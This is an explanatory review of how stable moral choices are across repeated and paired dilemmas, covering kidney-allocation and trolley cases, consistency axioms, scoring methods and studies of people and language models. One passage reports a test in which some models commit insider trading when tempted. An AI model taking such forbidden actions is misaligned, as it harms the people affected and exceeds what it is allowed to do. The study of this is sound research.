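# How stable moral choices are across paired hypothetical dilemmas, in people and in language models

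## Moral dilemmas, pairs and preferences

The simplest way to check whether a moral choice is stable is to ask for it twice. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A has two young children and would gain eight years of life from the transplant. Patient B has no children, would gain twelve years and has waited longer. On Monday a volunteer reads these facts and gives the kidney to A. On Friday the volunteer reads them again and gives it to B. The volunteer may have reconsidered during the week, found the two patients about equal all along, or guessed both times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, which repeated six kidney scenarios within and across sessions.

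Psychologists and economists have many versions of this test, and researchers now also run them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The interest is partly practical, because people already use these models as decision aids. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as examples, all fields where decisions routinely trade one moral value against another. Someone who takes a model's advice would want to know whether typing the two options in the opposite order would have reversed it.

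### What a moral dilemma is

A hypothetical moral dilemma is a short invented story in which moral reasons conflict and the reader has to say what to do. The best-known examples come from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Either action would kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man, as *Virtual Morality* notes. Researchers call the answer that saves more people "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological", after the moral theories that put outcomes and rules first, respectively.

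The kidney case differs in that nobody has to push anyone, both patients have the same kind of claim, and one of them will go without the kidney whatever the chooser does. It also suits tests of stability better than the trolley case, because an experimenter can adjust it in small steps, such as one more year on the waiting list or one fewer drink per day before the diagnosis.

Critics often say trolley dilemmas are too far-fetched to reveal much about anyone's morals. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review work that uses more realistic cases, such as the 2014 argument over whether to fly an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia for treatment. Realistic cases help, but researchers still face the more basic difficulty of working out what in a dilemma a respondent is reacting to.

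### Choice, judgment, preference and principle

The volunteer makes a choice by giving the kidney to A, and a judgment by saying that this is acceptable or rating it six out of seven for rightness. A preference is the comparison that may lie behind the choice, in which the volunteer ranks A's claim above B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as "subjective comparative evaluations", which means they belong to a particular person or group and always rank one thing against another. A moral principle, such as "save the most years of life", is more general and covers thousands of pairs of patients whom the volunteer will never read about.

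People's judgments about a moral dilemma can differ from what they say they would do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and followed each with two questions, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?". The students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some were willing to do what they had just called unacceptable. On everyday problems with no moral content, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one at the same price, students gave the sensible answer to each question 89% of the time. The gap in the moral dilemmas also depended on the victim. When the victim was a stranger, students called the sacrifice acceptable 50% of the time and said they would carry it out 58% of the time, but for a parent, child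 or sibling the order reversed, to 38% and 30%. An experimenter who asked the two questions on different days would therefore find many apparent changes of mind among people whose views had not changed.

Even a question that asks for a judgment can be ambiguous. Many trolley studies asked whether an act was "appropriate", and *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out that this could mean either permissible or required. A volunteer who thinks it is permissible to give the kidney to either patient can answer yes to both "Is it appropriate to give it to A?" and the same question about B without contradiction.

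Inferring a preference from a choice is harder, because nobody can observe a preference directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was influential, but economists have largely not followed it. One problem with the definition is that choices also depend on beliefs. For example, a volunteer who wrongly thinks A has found another donor will pick B while still ranking A's claim higher. Another problem is that people sometimes have no ranking to express, though a survey that forces a choice will still record an answer. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of a particular friend.

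### Why a second answer helps

A single answer to a two-option question cannot establish a stable preference. Even someone who tosses a coin will give an answer, and several different states of mind can lead to the same answer.

Gawronski and Ng use the footbridge dilemma to illustrate how the same choice can reflect different motives. A person who refuses to push the man may hold firmly to a rule against killing, or may simply dislike acting in a terrible situation. Willingness to push is just as ambiguous. People with high levels of psychopathy choose the sacrifice more often than others do, probably because they care less about harming the one rather than more about saving the five. To separate the rule from the dislike of acting, Gawronski and Ng describe a second story in which the man is about to fall off the bridge into the trolley's path, which would save the five, and the reader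 could grab his arm. Someone who puts the norm of protecting him first will refuse to push him in the original story but grab him in this one, while someone who would rather not act will do nothing in either. Their full method uses four versions of every dilemma, which combine whether acting does more good than harm with whether a moral norm forbids or demands the act.

Tests of stability use paired dilemmas, which are two moral choice problems that an experimenter builds so that a stated principle of consistency links the answers. If the chooser has a settled view and the difference between the two versions should not matter, the answers should agree. A single match is weak evidence of a settled view, since someone who answers by tossing a coin will also match their own earlier answer half the time. Researchers therefore use many pairs or many repeats, and economists have formal axioms and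 scores for assessing the results.

There are seven main ways to build a pair, and the kidney case can illustrate all of them.

- Repeat the question later with the same two patients.
- Reword it so that the facts stay put, for instance by giving the chance that the new kidney survives in place of the chance that it fails.
- Reorder it by listing B before A, or by moving the whole case to a different place in the questionnaire.
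- Change how the cases are judged, by asking for a rating of each patient alone and then for a choice between them side by side.
- Change a third option, for example by adding a patient whose claim is plainly weaker than A's but not plainly weaker than B's.
- Change the surrounding story, by moving the same decision from a city hospital to a field clinic or by telling it from the surgeon's point of view.
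- Link choices in a chain, A against B, B against C and A against C, and see if one ranking fits all three.

### How a language model answers a dilemma

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words, numbers or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. When the model receives a dilemma, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next position. Because this draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different occasions.

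Experimenters who want a clear choice from a model ask for a one-token answer. Wasson and colleagues showed models two sentences, each describing something morally wrong, and asked for only the number of the worse one. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly rather than sampling an answer, then divided each by the sum of the two. If a model gives 0.69 to "1" and 0.30 to "2", the probability of choosing situation 1 is 0.69/0.99, or about 70%. This calculation leaves out little, because the two numerals together received on average at least 98% of the probability in every model they tested.

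Some companies do not release these first-token probabilities, so experimenters must estimate them by collecting repeated answers and counting. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) did this for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 answers per distribution. Counting estimates the same quantity, but with more noise. In a study of shopping choices, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods over 1,000 runs and found nearly identical averages, but much more scatter in the sampled answers. With 20 answers, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

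That comparison held at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that rescales the probabilities before the draw, as *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Low values favour the likeliest token even more strongly, and very high ones can produce gibberish. For a choice between two answers, if the first has probability $p$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

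$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

The effect on apparent stability is large. Take a model that leans 70 to 30 towards patient A:

| Temperature | Chance of answering A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.04% |

The model's leaning is the same in every row, but its choices look undecided at temperature 1 and almost perfectly steady at 0.1. A figure for how often a model repeats its answers therefore means very little without the temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much repeated moral ratings vary. It reports its benchmark at temperature 0.1 and shows that the variation approaches zero as the temperature does.

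The stability of answers also varies by model and type of dilemma, even at the same temperature. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gave four models each dilemma 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 52% of the combinations of model and scenario, all 100 answers were the same. This share was 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 33% for Mistral Large. It was 70% for dilemmas about saving many lives or few, and 40% for those about saving the young or the old.

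*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested something closer to conduct, using a scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. Changing the temperature shifted one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every setting. Rates also varied by 3 to 10 points between runs of 300 trials at the same temperature, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. Some of it is chance (the share of heads in 300 tosses of a fair coin is commonly two or three points away from 50%), but the results show that a low temperature does not guarantee repeatable results.

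Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The answer is then no longer the first token, and its probability depends on the reasoning produced in that run. Two runs can reach opposite answers, each with near certainty. Wasson and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off in all five of their models. They acknowledge that models that elaborate first have reached different conclusions in other work, and that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption. The quick-answer method may also be getting harder to apply. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, although users can turn this off at most settings, and it rejects any request that changes the temperature.

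None of this has a close counterpart in the volunteer with the kidney. Between Monday and Friday, the volunteer may remember the first answer and stick to it to look consistent, or may come across a new reason. In the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds, while explaining their views, about whether a patient's dependants should count at all. A model normally keeps no trace of the last conversation when it starts a new one, and its parameters stay fixed unless the developer replaces it. Asking it a hundred times is more like asking a hundred copies of the volunteer at the same moment on Monday. The result shows how evenly balanced the answer was at that moment, but not whether a view lasts through a week of living with it, which the volunteer's second answer partly reflects.

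### Different answers to different cases

Someone who pulls the lever but will not push the man violates the principle "always save the greater number" but follows the principle "never use a person's death as a means". The worker on the side track dies as a side effect, whereas the man on the bridge dies so that his body can stop the trolley. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference matters, and no consistency test can settle the question. Before running a test, researchers have to choose a principle under which the change between the two versions is irrelevant. A switch between the same two options counts as a choice reversal only under such a principle, and the term describes the behaviour without explaining it.

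Wasson and colleagues regard it as plainly undesirable for a model to change its verdict because the two situations were presented in the opposite order. But they declined to call it a fault when a model ranked moral values differently for grave violations than for mild ones, since a sensible judge might do the same.

Rewording falls somewhere in between, because a new phrase can add a new fact. If patient B "still" drinks in Friday's version, the volunteer learns that B drank before, which is a reason to answer differently.

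A real change of mind is also different from noise, but telling them apart takes more than two answers. A volunteer who decided during the week that children should not count will probably choose B again the next Monday and the Friday after that, whereas one who was guessing will choose A about half the time.

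## What consistent choice requires and how it is scored

A paired test needs a rule for deciding when two answers conflict. Economists and psychologists have proposed several, mostly for gambles and purchases, and researchers who study moral choice have largely borrowed them. Some of these rules also work for choices between kidney patients, but others rule out choices that a thoughtful person might make deliberately.

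### Same facts, same answer

Description invariance is the rule that an answer should depend on the facts of a case and not on the words that convey them. A volunteer who gives the kidney to A after reading that the transplant has a 90% chance of lasting should still give it to A after reading that it has a 10% chance of failing. Write $P(A,B)$ for the probability that a chooser picks A over B. If $f$ and $g$ are two descriptions of the same pair, the rule is

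$$P_f(A,B) = P_g(A,B).$$

Framing effects violate description invariance. Order effects do too, because listing B first only redescribes the same two patients. It is hard to think of a moral reason to reject this rule, as long as the new wording adds no facts.

Procedure invariance extends the idea to the method of asking, so equivalent ways of eliciting a judgment should give the same pattern of answers. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) applies this to moral judgments. If the volunteer rates A's claim at six out of seven and B's at five, they should also choose A in a forced choice between the two. People often fail the financial version of this test. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that someone may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they turned down, and that researchers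 disagree about which answer to believe.

A moral agent has more grounds to object here, because two methods may not be equivalent. The students who called a sacrifice unacceptable but said they would carry it out were answering two different questions. The volunteer can also give both patients a six on a rating scale, but has to pick one in a forced choice.

### One ranking for every pair

Transitivity links three pairs. Let $x \succeq y$ mean that x is at least as wrong as y. Then

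$$x \succeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succeq z \ \text{ imply } \ x \succeq z.$$

Wasson and colleagues illustrate inconsistent choice with an imagined language model that has to pick a military target. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would wreck an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no wrongness scores can fit all three judgments, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

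The classic argument against such cycles is the money pump. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and will end up holding C again with less money.

Even so, a sensible rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three patients need a kidney transplant. A would gain 10 years from it and has waited six, B would gain 11 and has waited four, and C would gain 12 and has waited two. A doctor gives priority to years gained, but considers the forecasts too rough for a one-year gap to matter and decides those cases by waiting time. The doctor picks A over B and B over C, but C over A, because a two-year gap is large enough to matter. Rieskamp and colleagues describe the same habit in choices between gambles and regard it as an efficient use of attention. But when all three patients are waiting at once, the rule rejects each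 of them in favour of another. The doctor then needs some other way to choose among them, which is a practical reason to want transitivity even if each separate verdict was defensible.

### What a third option may change

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, says that the choice between A and B should not depend on a third option. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave it a strict form in 1959, the constant ratio rule. For any menu $S$ that contains both A and B,

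$$\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B\})} = \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)}.$$

If a volunteer picks patient A over patient B for a kidney 60% of the time, the ratio of A's share to B's is 1.5. If patient C is then added and gets the kidney half the time, A's share should fall to 30% and B's to 20%, which keeps the ratio at 1.5. Psychologists usually test a weaker version that concerns only the order. If A is chosen over C at least as often as B is, then A should also be chosen over any other patient D at least as often as B is. Rieskamp and colleagues prefer the weaker version because a small change in the strength of a preference is enough to change the ratio.

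Regularity is a different and more modest limit on what a third option can do. Adding an option may take choices away from A, but should never give A more:

$$P(A \mid \{A,B\}) \ \ge\ P(A \mid \{A,B,C\}).$$

The constant ratio rule is the easiest of all these requirements to reject. The economist Gerard Debreu's counterexample from 1960, which Rieskamp and colleagues retell, concerns a music lover who is choosing between a Beethoven recording and a Debussy one when a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony turns up. The kidney version is just as simple. Suppose a volunteer cannot decide whether children or years of life matter more, and so picks A, the parent, half the time. A second parent with the same prospects as A joins the list. The volunteer is still torn between the same two considerations, so B keeps 50% and the parents get 25% each. The ratio of A to B has gone from 1 to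 0.5, and nothing has gone wrong. (A volunteer who draws lots because every patient deserves an equal chance would give each a third, and would satisfy Luce's rule.)

This example is consistent with regularity, since A lost choices and B gained none. Anyone defending a violation would have to argue that the new option carried information. For example, if a third patient stands to gain only two years, the volunteer might conclude that A's eight years is a good result for this disease, and view A more favourably. That defence is weaker when the dilemma already states every relevant figure.

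### Many menus at once

Some moral choices are about how much to give to whom. Suppose a health official has $120 a month to spend on vaccine doses for two regions, and prices change between January and February.

| Month | Price per dose, north | Price per dose, south | Doses bought, north | Doses bought, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1 | $2 | 20 | 50 |
| February | $2 | $1 | 50 | 20 |

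February's doses would have cost $90 in January, so the official could have bought them and had $30 left for more. The official bought January's split instead, which reveals a preference for it. But January's doses would also have cost $90 in February, so February's purchase reveals the opposite preference. No single ranking that places more doses above fewer can explain both purchases.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a long chain of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the formal statement. Let $x_t$ be the bundle that someone buys at prices $p_t$. It is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if $x_s$ was affordable at the time, meaning $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. Write $x_t \, R \, x_s$ if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. GARP then requires that

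$$x_t \, R \, x_s \ \text{ implies } \ p_s \cdot x_t \ \ge\ p_s \cdot x_s.$$

In words, if the person's choices reveal that they prefer another bundle to $x_s$, that bundle must not have been cheaper than $x_s$ when they bought $x_s$. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function, one that always values more over less, would have produced them all.

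Afriat also proposed a score for how close a person's choices come to being consistent, the critical cost efficiency index. A comparison counts only if the rejected bundle would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the person spent, and the score is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent chooser gets 1, and the official gets 0.75, because $90 is 75% of $120.

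Andrews stresses that passing shows coherence but doesn't show whether the aims are good. An official who always spent the whole budget on the north and nothing on the south would get a perfect score. An official can also fail for a decent reason. High prices may mean that a region is remote and that others have neglected it, so an official might send more doses there because they cost more. GARP doesn't account for that reason, since it treats prices only as limits on what the official could buy.

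### Errors, or rankings that move

Almost nobody would satisfy these rules if a single violation counted as failure. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people shown the same pair of gambles twice typically change their choice on about a quarter of the pairs. They also describe an experiment in which 53 people were given the same hundred choices in each of five sessions, and only one person gave identical answers in all of the last three. Some people may have changed their answers because they found the two gambles equally good but had to pick one. Tests therefore apply the rules to probabilities of choice, and there are two main accounts of where the randomness comes from.

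On one account the chooser has a single fixed ranking and sometimes makes a mistake in applying it. If x ranks above y, the chooser should pick x with at least some minimum probability $\lambda$:

$$P(x,y) \ge \lambda \quad \text{whenever x ranks above y.}$$

Wasson and colleagues test two values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, a majority of answers on every pair must follow the ranking. With $\lambda = 9/10$, at least nine in ten answers on every pair must follow it. A volunteer who picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 55% meets the first standard with the ranking A, B, C, but not the second.

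The other account is the random utility model, in which the chooser makes no errors but the ranking changes. The volunteer might think mostly about children on Monday and about waiting times on Friday, and have a complete, transitive ranking on both days. If $U_x$ is the value x happens to have at the moment of choice, then $P(x,y) = \Pr(U_x > U_y)$.

This model has a testable consequence. Suppose the volunteer ranks x above y on 80% of days and y above z on 70%. Both must hold on at least 50% of days, because the exceptions can cover at most 20% plus 30%. On every one of those days x ranks above z, so $P(x,z)$ cannot be below 50%. The general form is the triangle inequality:

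$$P(x,y) + P(y,z) - P(x,z) \le 1.$$

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* explains that checking this inequality on every ordered triple is a complete test for up to five options. With more than five, that check is not enough. Wasson and colleagues had seven moral values, so they checked directly whether a model's 21 pairwise probabilities could come from a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings.

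A chooser can satisfy either account and fail the other. Someone who always picks x over y and y over z, but tosses a coin between x and z, passes the majority standard. But the triangle sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so no mixture of rankings could produce those answers. Conversely, over ten days a volunteer might rank the options x, y, z on four days; y, z, x on two; z, x, y on two; and z, y, x on two. Each day's ranking is transitive, but x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x on six days each, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

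Choices can therefore be unstable but still transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports this pattern in patients with injuries to the front of the brain. Random utility also implies regularity, which means that adding option C to a choice between A and B cannot raise A's share, because whenever A ranks above both B and C it also ranks above B. An experiment in which a decoy raises A's share is thus evidence against every model of this type.

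Separating mistakes from changes of ranking requires repeating choices at two time scales. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of trials but may differ between blocks, so a reversal within a block must be an error. Suppose a volunteer slips on 5% of answers. Two answers from the same session will then differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If answers from different sessions differ 16% of the time, slips alone cannot explain the difference, and the chance of a real change between sessions is about 8%. *Moral Change or Noise?* allows this comparison because it includes repeats both within and between sessions. Participants who remembered their earlier answers would make errors look rarer than they are, so the experimenters shuffled the order of the features and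 the positions of the two patients each time.

### The scores, and how a guesser would do

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes between two versions. A chooser who picks A with probability $p$ on each of two independent askings will flip with probability

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 18% at $p = 0.9$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$. That is the noise floor, and a flip rate means little until one subtracts it. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small surface edits to 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models changed their verdicts 7.5% of the time. But they disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time when Sachdeva simply ran the same dilemma again, so the edits may have done almost nothing.

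Flip rates can also miss an effect of wording. If a chooser picks A with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another, the flip rate is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. When $p = 0.5$, the flip rate is 50% for any $q$, so a new wording could raise an undecided volunteer's probability of choosing A from 50% to 90% without changing the flip rate.

Response stability measures how consistently a person answers the same question when asked it many times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) calculate it as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer, so someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answers by tossing a coin will usually score higher, because ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Averaging the coin-tosser's score over all possible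 splits gives the following baselines.

| Times asked | Expected stability of a coin-tosser |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 54% |

A stability of 75% is therefore weak evidence of a leaning after two askings but strong evidence after a hundred. Stability and flip rates also use different scales. Someone who picks A nine times in ten is about 90% stable but flips 18% of the time, so "10% instability" in one study and "18% flips" in another may describe identical behaviour.

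Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance across a whole set of dilemmas. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share one would expect from two unrelated sets of answers with the same overall leanings, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A respondent who ticks "sacrifice the one" on 90% of dilemmas without reading them will give matching answers on about 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²) if they fill in the questionnaire twice. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be about zero. *Moral Change or Noise?* uses a closely related statistic to compare statistical models of the same person's choices in different sessions. Kappa is very sensitive to small differences when answers are nearly uniform. Someone who approves of 49 sacrifices out of 50 each time, with a different exception each time, gives the same answer on 96% of the dilemmas but gets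 a kappa slightly below zero.

Studies that collect ratings usually report a test–retest correlation, $r$, which is 1 when the second ratings are a perfect straight-line function of the first and 0 when there is no linear relation. Correlation is a poor guide to reversals. Say eight people rate a sacrifice on a seven-point scale, where four is neutral:

| | Persons 1–2 | Persons 3–4 | Persons 5–6 | Persons 7–8 |
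|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Second week | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Half of them have crossed from one side to the other, and $r$ is 0.8. The people with extreme views hold the correlation up.

Real data show a milder form of this. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The overall correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, while 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. The dilemma "Baby" had a higher correlation than "Transplant" (0.74 against 0.61) but also more reversals (12% against 8%, though the margins of error overlap). People who reversed on "Transplant" moved further, by 4.6 points on average against 3.4 for "Baby", and large moves lower the correlation.

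For decoy experiments the useful score concerns the direction of the reversals. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked people to choose a rescue plan after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33. In one version the third plan had a 40% chance of saving 22, which is plainly worse than A. In the other it had a 25% chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B. The plan that beats the decoy is the target and its rival is the competitor. A person who picks A in the first version and B in the second has made a target reversal, and one who does the opposite has made a competitor reversal. The score is

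$$\frac{\text{target reversals}}{\text{target reversals} + \text{competitor reversals}}.$$

If A and B are equally likely to be chosen and the decoy has no effect, 25% of pairs will be target reversals, 25% competitor reversals and 50% consistent. The score is then 0.5. It is still 0.5 if people prefer A, because each kind of reversal has probability $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing A. A report that 20% of people "followed the decoy" is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the decoy had an effect. Suppose instead that the decoy works, and each plan gets 60% of choices when it is the target and 40% when it is the competitor. Target reversals rise to 36%, competitor reversals fall to 16%, and the score is 0.69. These shares would also violate regularity, which says that adding a decoy can never raise a plan's share. A and B together get 100% of choices without a decoy, so their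 shares as targets cannot add up to more than 100%, but here they add up to 120%. The score needs plenty of data because it does not count consistent pairs. Hao and Lewis did not calculate it for individuals, who had answered only ten pairs each.

Three options form three pairs, which can be answered in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, so random answers form a cycle 25% of the time and look transitive the other 75%. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of how female fish choose among three males, uses the same 25% baseline. A test with seven options is much harder to pass by luck, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of answers, or 0.24%, fit a ranking.

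It is also easier to fail by accident. Someone with a firm ranking who follows it in 90% of choices will produce a cycle in 9% of triples. Counting cycles without a model of error can therefore make carelessness look like a lack of preferences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object to that study's index of intransitivity on similar grounds. They reclassify its participants using the majority standard and the random utility model.

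### What averages hide

Many experiments show one version of a dilemma to one group and the other version to a second group. Suppose 60% choose A under the first wording and 50% under the second. The share of people who would have switched could be as low as 10%, if everyone who switched went from A to B, or as high as 90%, if 50% went from A to B and 40% went from B to A. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for showing both versions to the same people.

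Averages can also create a ranking that nobody holds. Here three people compare four patients, and each cell gives the winner.

| | A or B | B or C | C or D | A or C | B or D | A or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C | **C** | B | A |
| Person 2 | A | B | C | A | **D** | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C | A | B | **D** |
| Majority | A | B | C | A | B | A |

The majority ranks A, B, C and D consistently, in that order, but each person's preferences are circular. Person 1 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, person 2 goes in a circle through B, C and D, and person 3 does so through A, B and D. Wasson and colleagues found the same problem within single language models, where averaging over sets of questions produced consistent rankings that matched none of the sets. They also point out that if every set fits the random utility model, their average does too, because a mixture of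 mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings. The average can also fit when the separate sets do not. Under the majority standard, averaging can turn a failure into a fit or a fit into a failure.

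## Asking the same dilemma again

Psychologists have asked people the same trolley-style dilemmas about a week apart, and the same choices between two kidney patients as many as twenty times in two weeks. People mostly give the same answers in easy cases but change a noticeable share of their answers in hard ones. Researchers have found it much harder to determine why people change their answers than to measure how often they do.

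### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked 122 adults whether a sacrifice was appropriate in each of five dilemmas, then asked them again at least eight days later. They averaged each person's yes and no answers within a session, and the two averages correlated at 0.66. They considered this highly consistent, but the correlation describes people's general leanings, so someone who approved three of the five sacrifices each time would look perfectly consistent even if only one of the three was the same. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to shift answers. People's ranking relative to one another again stayed stable, almost perfectly once the judgments were pooled. A general leaning towards or against sacrifice therefore seems durable,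 but people's answers to any one dilemma could still change considerably.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of 288 people measured that movement directly. It also found a correlation of 0.66, but as an average over single dilemmas. Overall, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The people who crossed moved 3.6 points on average, so few of these changes were slight. A little over half of the participants crossed on at least one dilemma, but only about one in twenty crossed on more than two. A psychologist who labels people utilitarian or deontological from a single dilemma would therefore have to relabel about one in seven a week later.

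Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared sacrificial dilemmas with items from two standard moral questionnaires and found similar results on three measures of stability. This doesn't suggest that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable, as one might expect if they were unusually hard.

Some of the people who crossed the midpoint may have had a good reason, since they had a week to think about the dilemmas or argue about them with friends. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round after another week, and 241 people gave usable answers. Someone who had reconsidered for good should have stayed on the same side of the midpoint in the third round. But the odds of crossing between the second and third rounds were about five times as high where the person had already crossed between the first and second.

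Chance variation around a fixed leaning produces the same pattern. Suppose someone's answers fall on one side of the scale 90% of the time and on the other side 10%, at random. In the week after a crossing, this person has a 50% chance of crossing again, most often by returning to their usual side. After two answers on the same side, the chance is only 11%.

The participants' own accounts are consistent with this. About 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, and these people accounted for only 19% of the crossings in the first interval. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to cross. These results make reasoned revision an unlikely explanation for most of the movement. They don't rule it out altogether, because people are poor at reporting why they changed their minds and nobody in the study gave participants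 new arguments to consider.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Two or three answers per dilemma are too few to show whether a particular person is undecided. Boerstler and colleagues collected many more. Their participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks and chose between two kidney patients 60 times in each session. Most of the pairs were random combinations of features, but six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. A participant in the second study could therefore see the same pair twenty times.

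The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be contested. In one contested pair from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. These are the results for all six pairs in that study, which had 52 usable participants.

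| Pair | Features that differ | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 5 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 4 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 (described above) | 5 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 5 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The group split almost evenly on the pair described above, yet the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would average 59%. So most of the disagreement was between people who each leaned clearly one way, and much less came from people who could not decide. The flip rate, allowing for how much participants varied, is about 20%, not far below the roughly 25% for repeated choices between gambles.

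Individuals varied widely around these averages. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time, while three or four scored below 60%, close to what random answers would produce. Only 5 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Answers were more stable in the first study, which had 19 usable participants, partly because two of its three supposedly contested pairs had a clear favourite. Stability was 90% on the pair that did divide people.

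Mis-clicks probably explain few of the changed answers, because participants in the second study saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't explain the changes either, since on the contested pairs people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice than on those that matched it (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described above). The number of differences to keep in mind cannot be the main cause, because the first easy pair differed on all five features and was still 99% stable.

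### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues found better support for a simpler idea, which is that people waver when the two patients seem about equal to them. Testing this requires an estimate of how much each person cares about each feature. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning many pairwise choices into scores. It gives every patient a priority score, the weighted sum of their features, and assumes that the odds of choosing A depend on the difference between the two scores:

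$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_j \beta_j \,(A_j - B_j).$$

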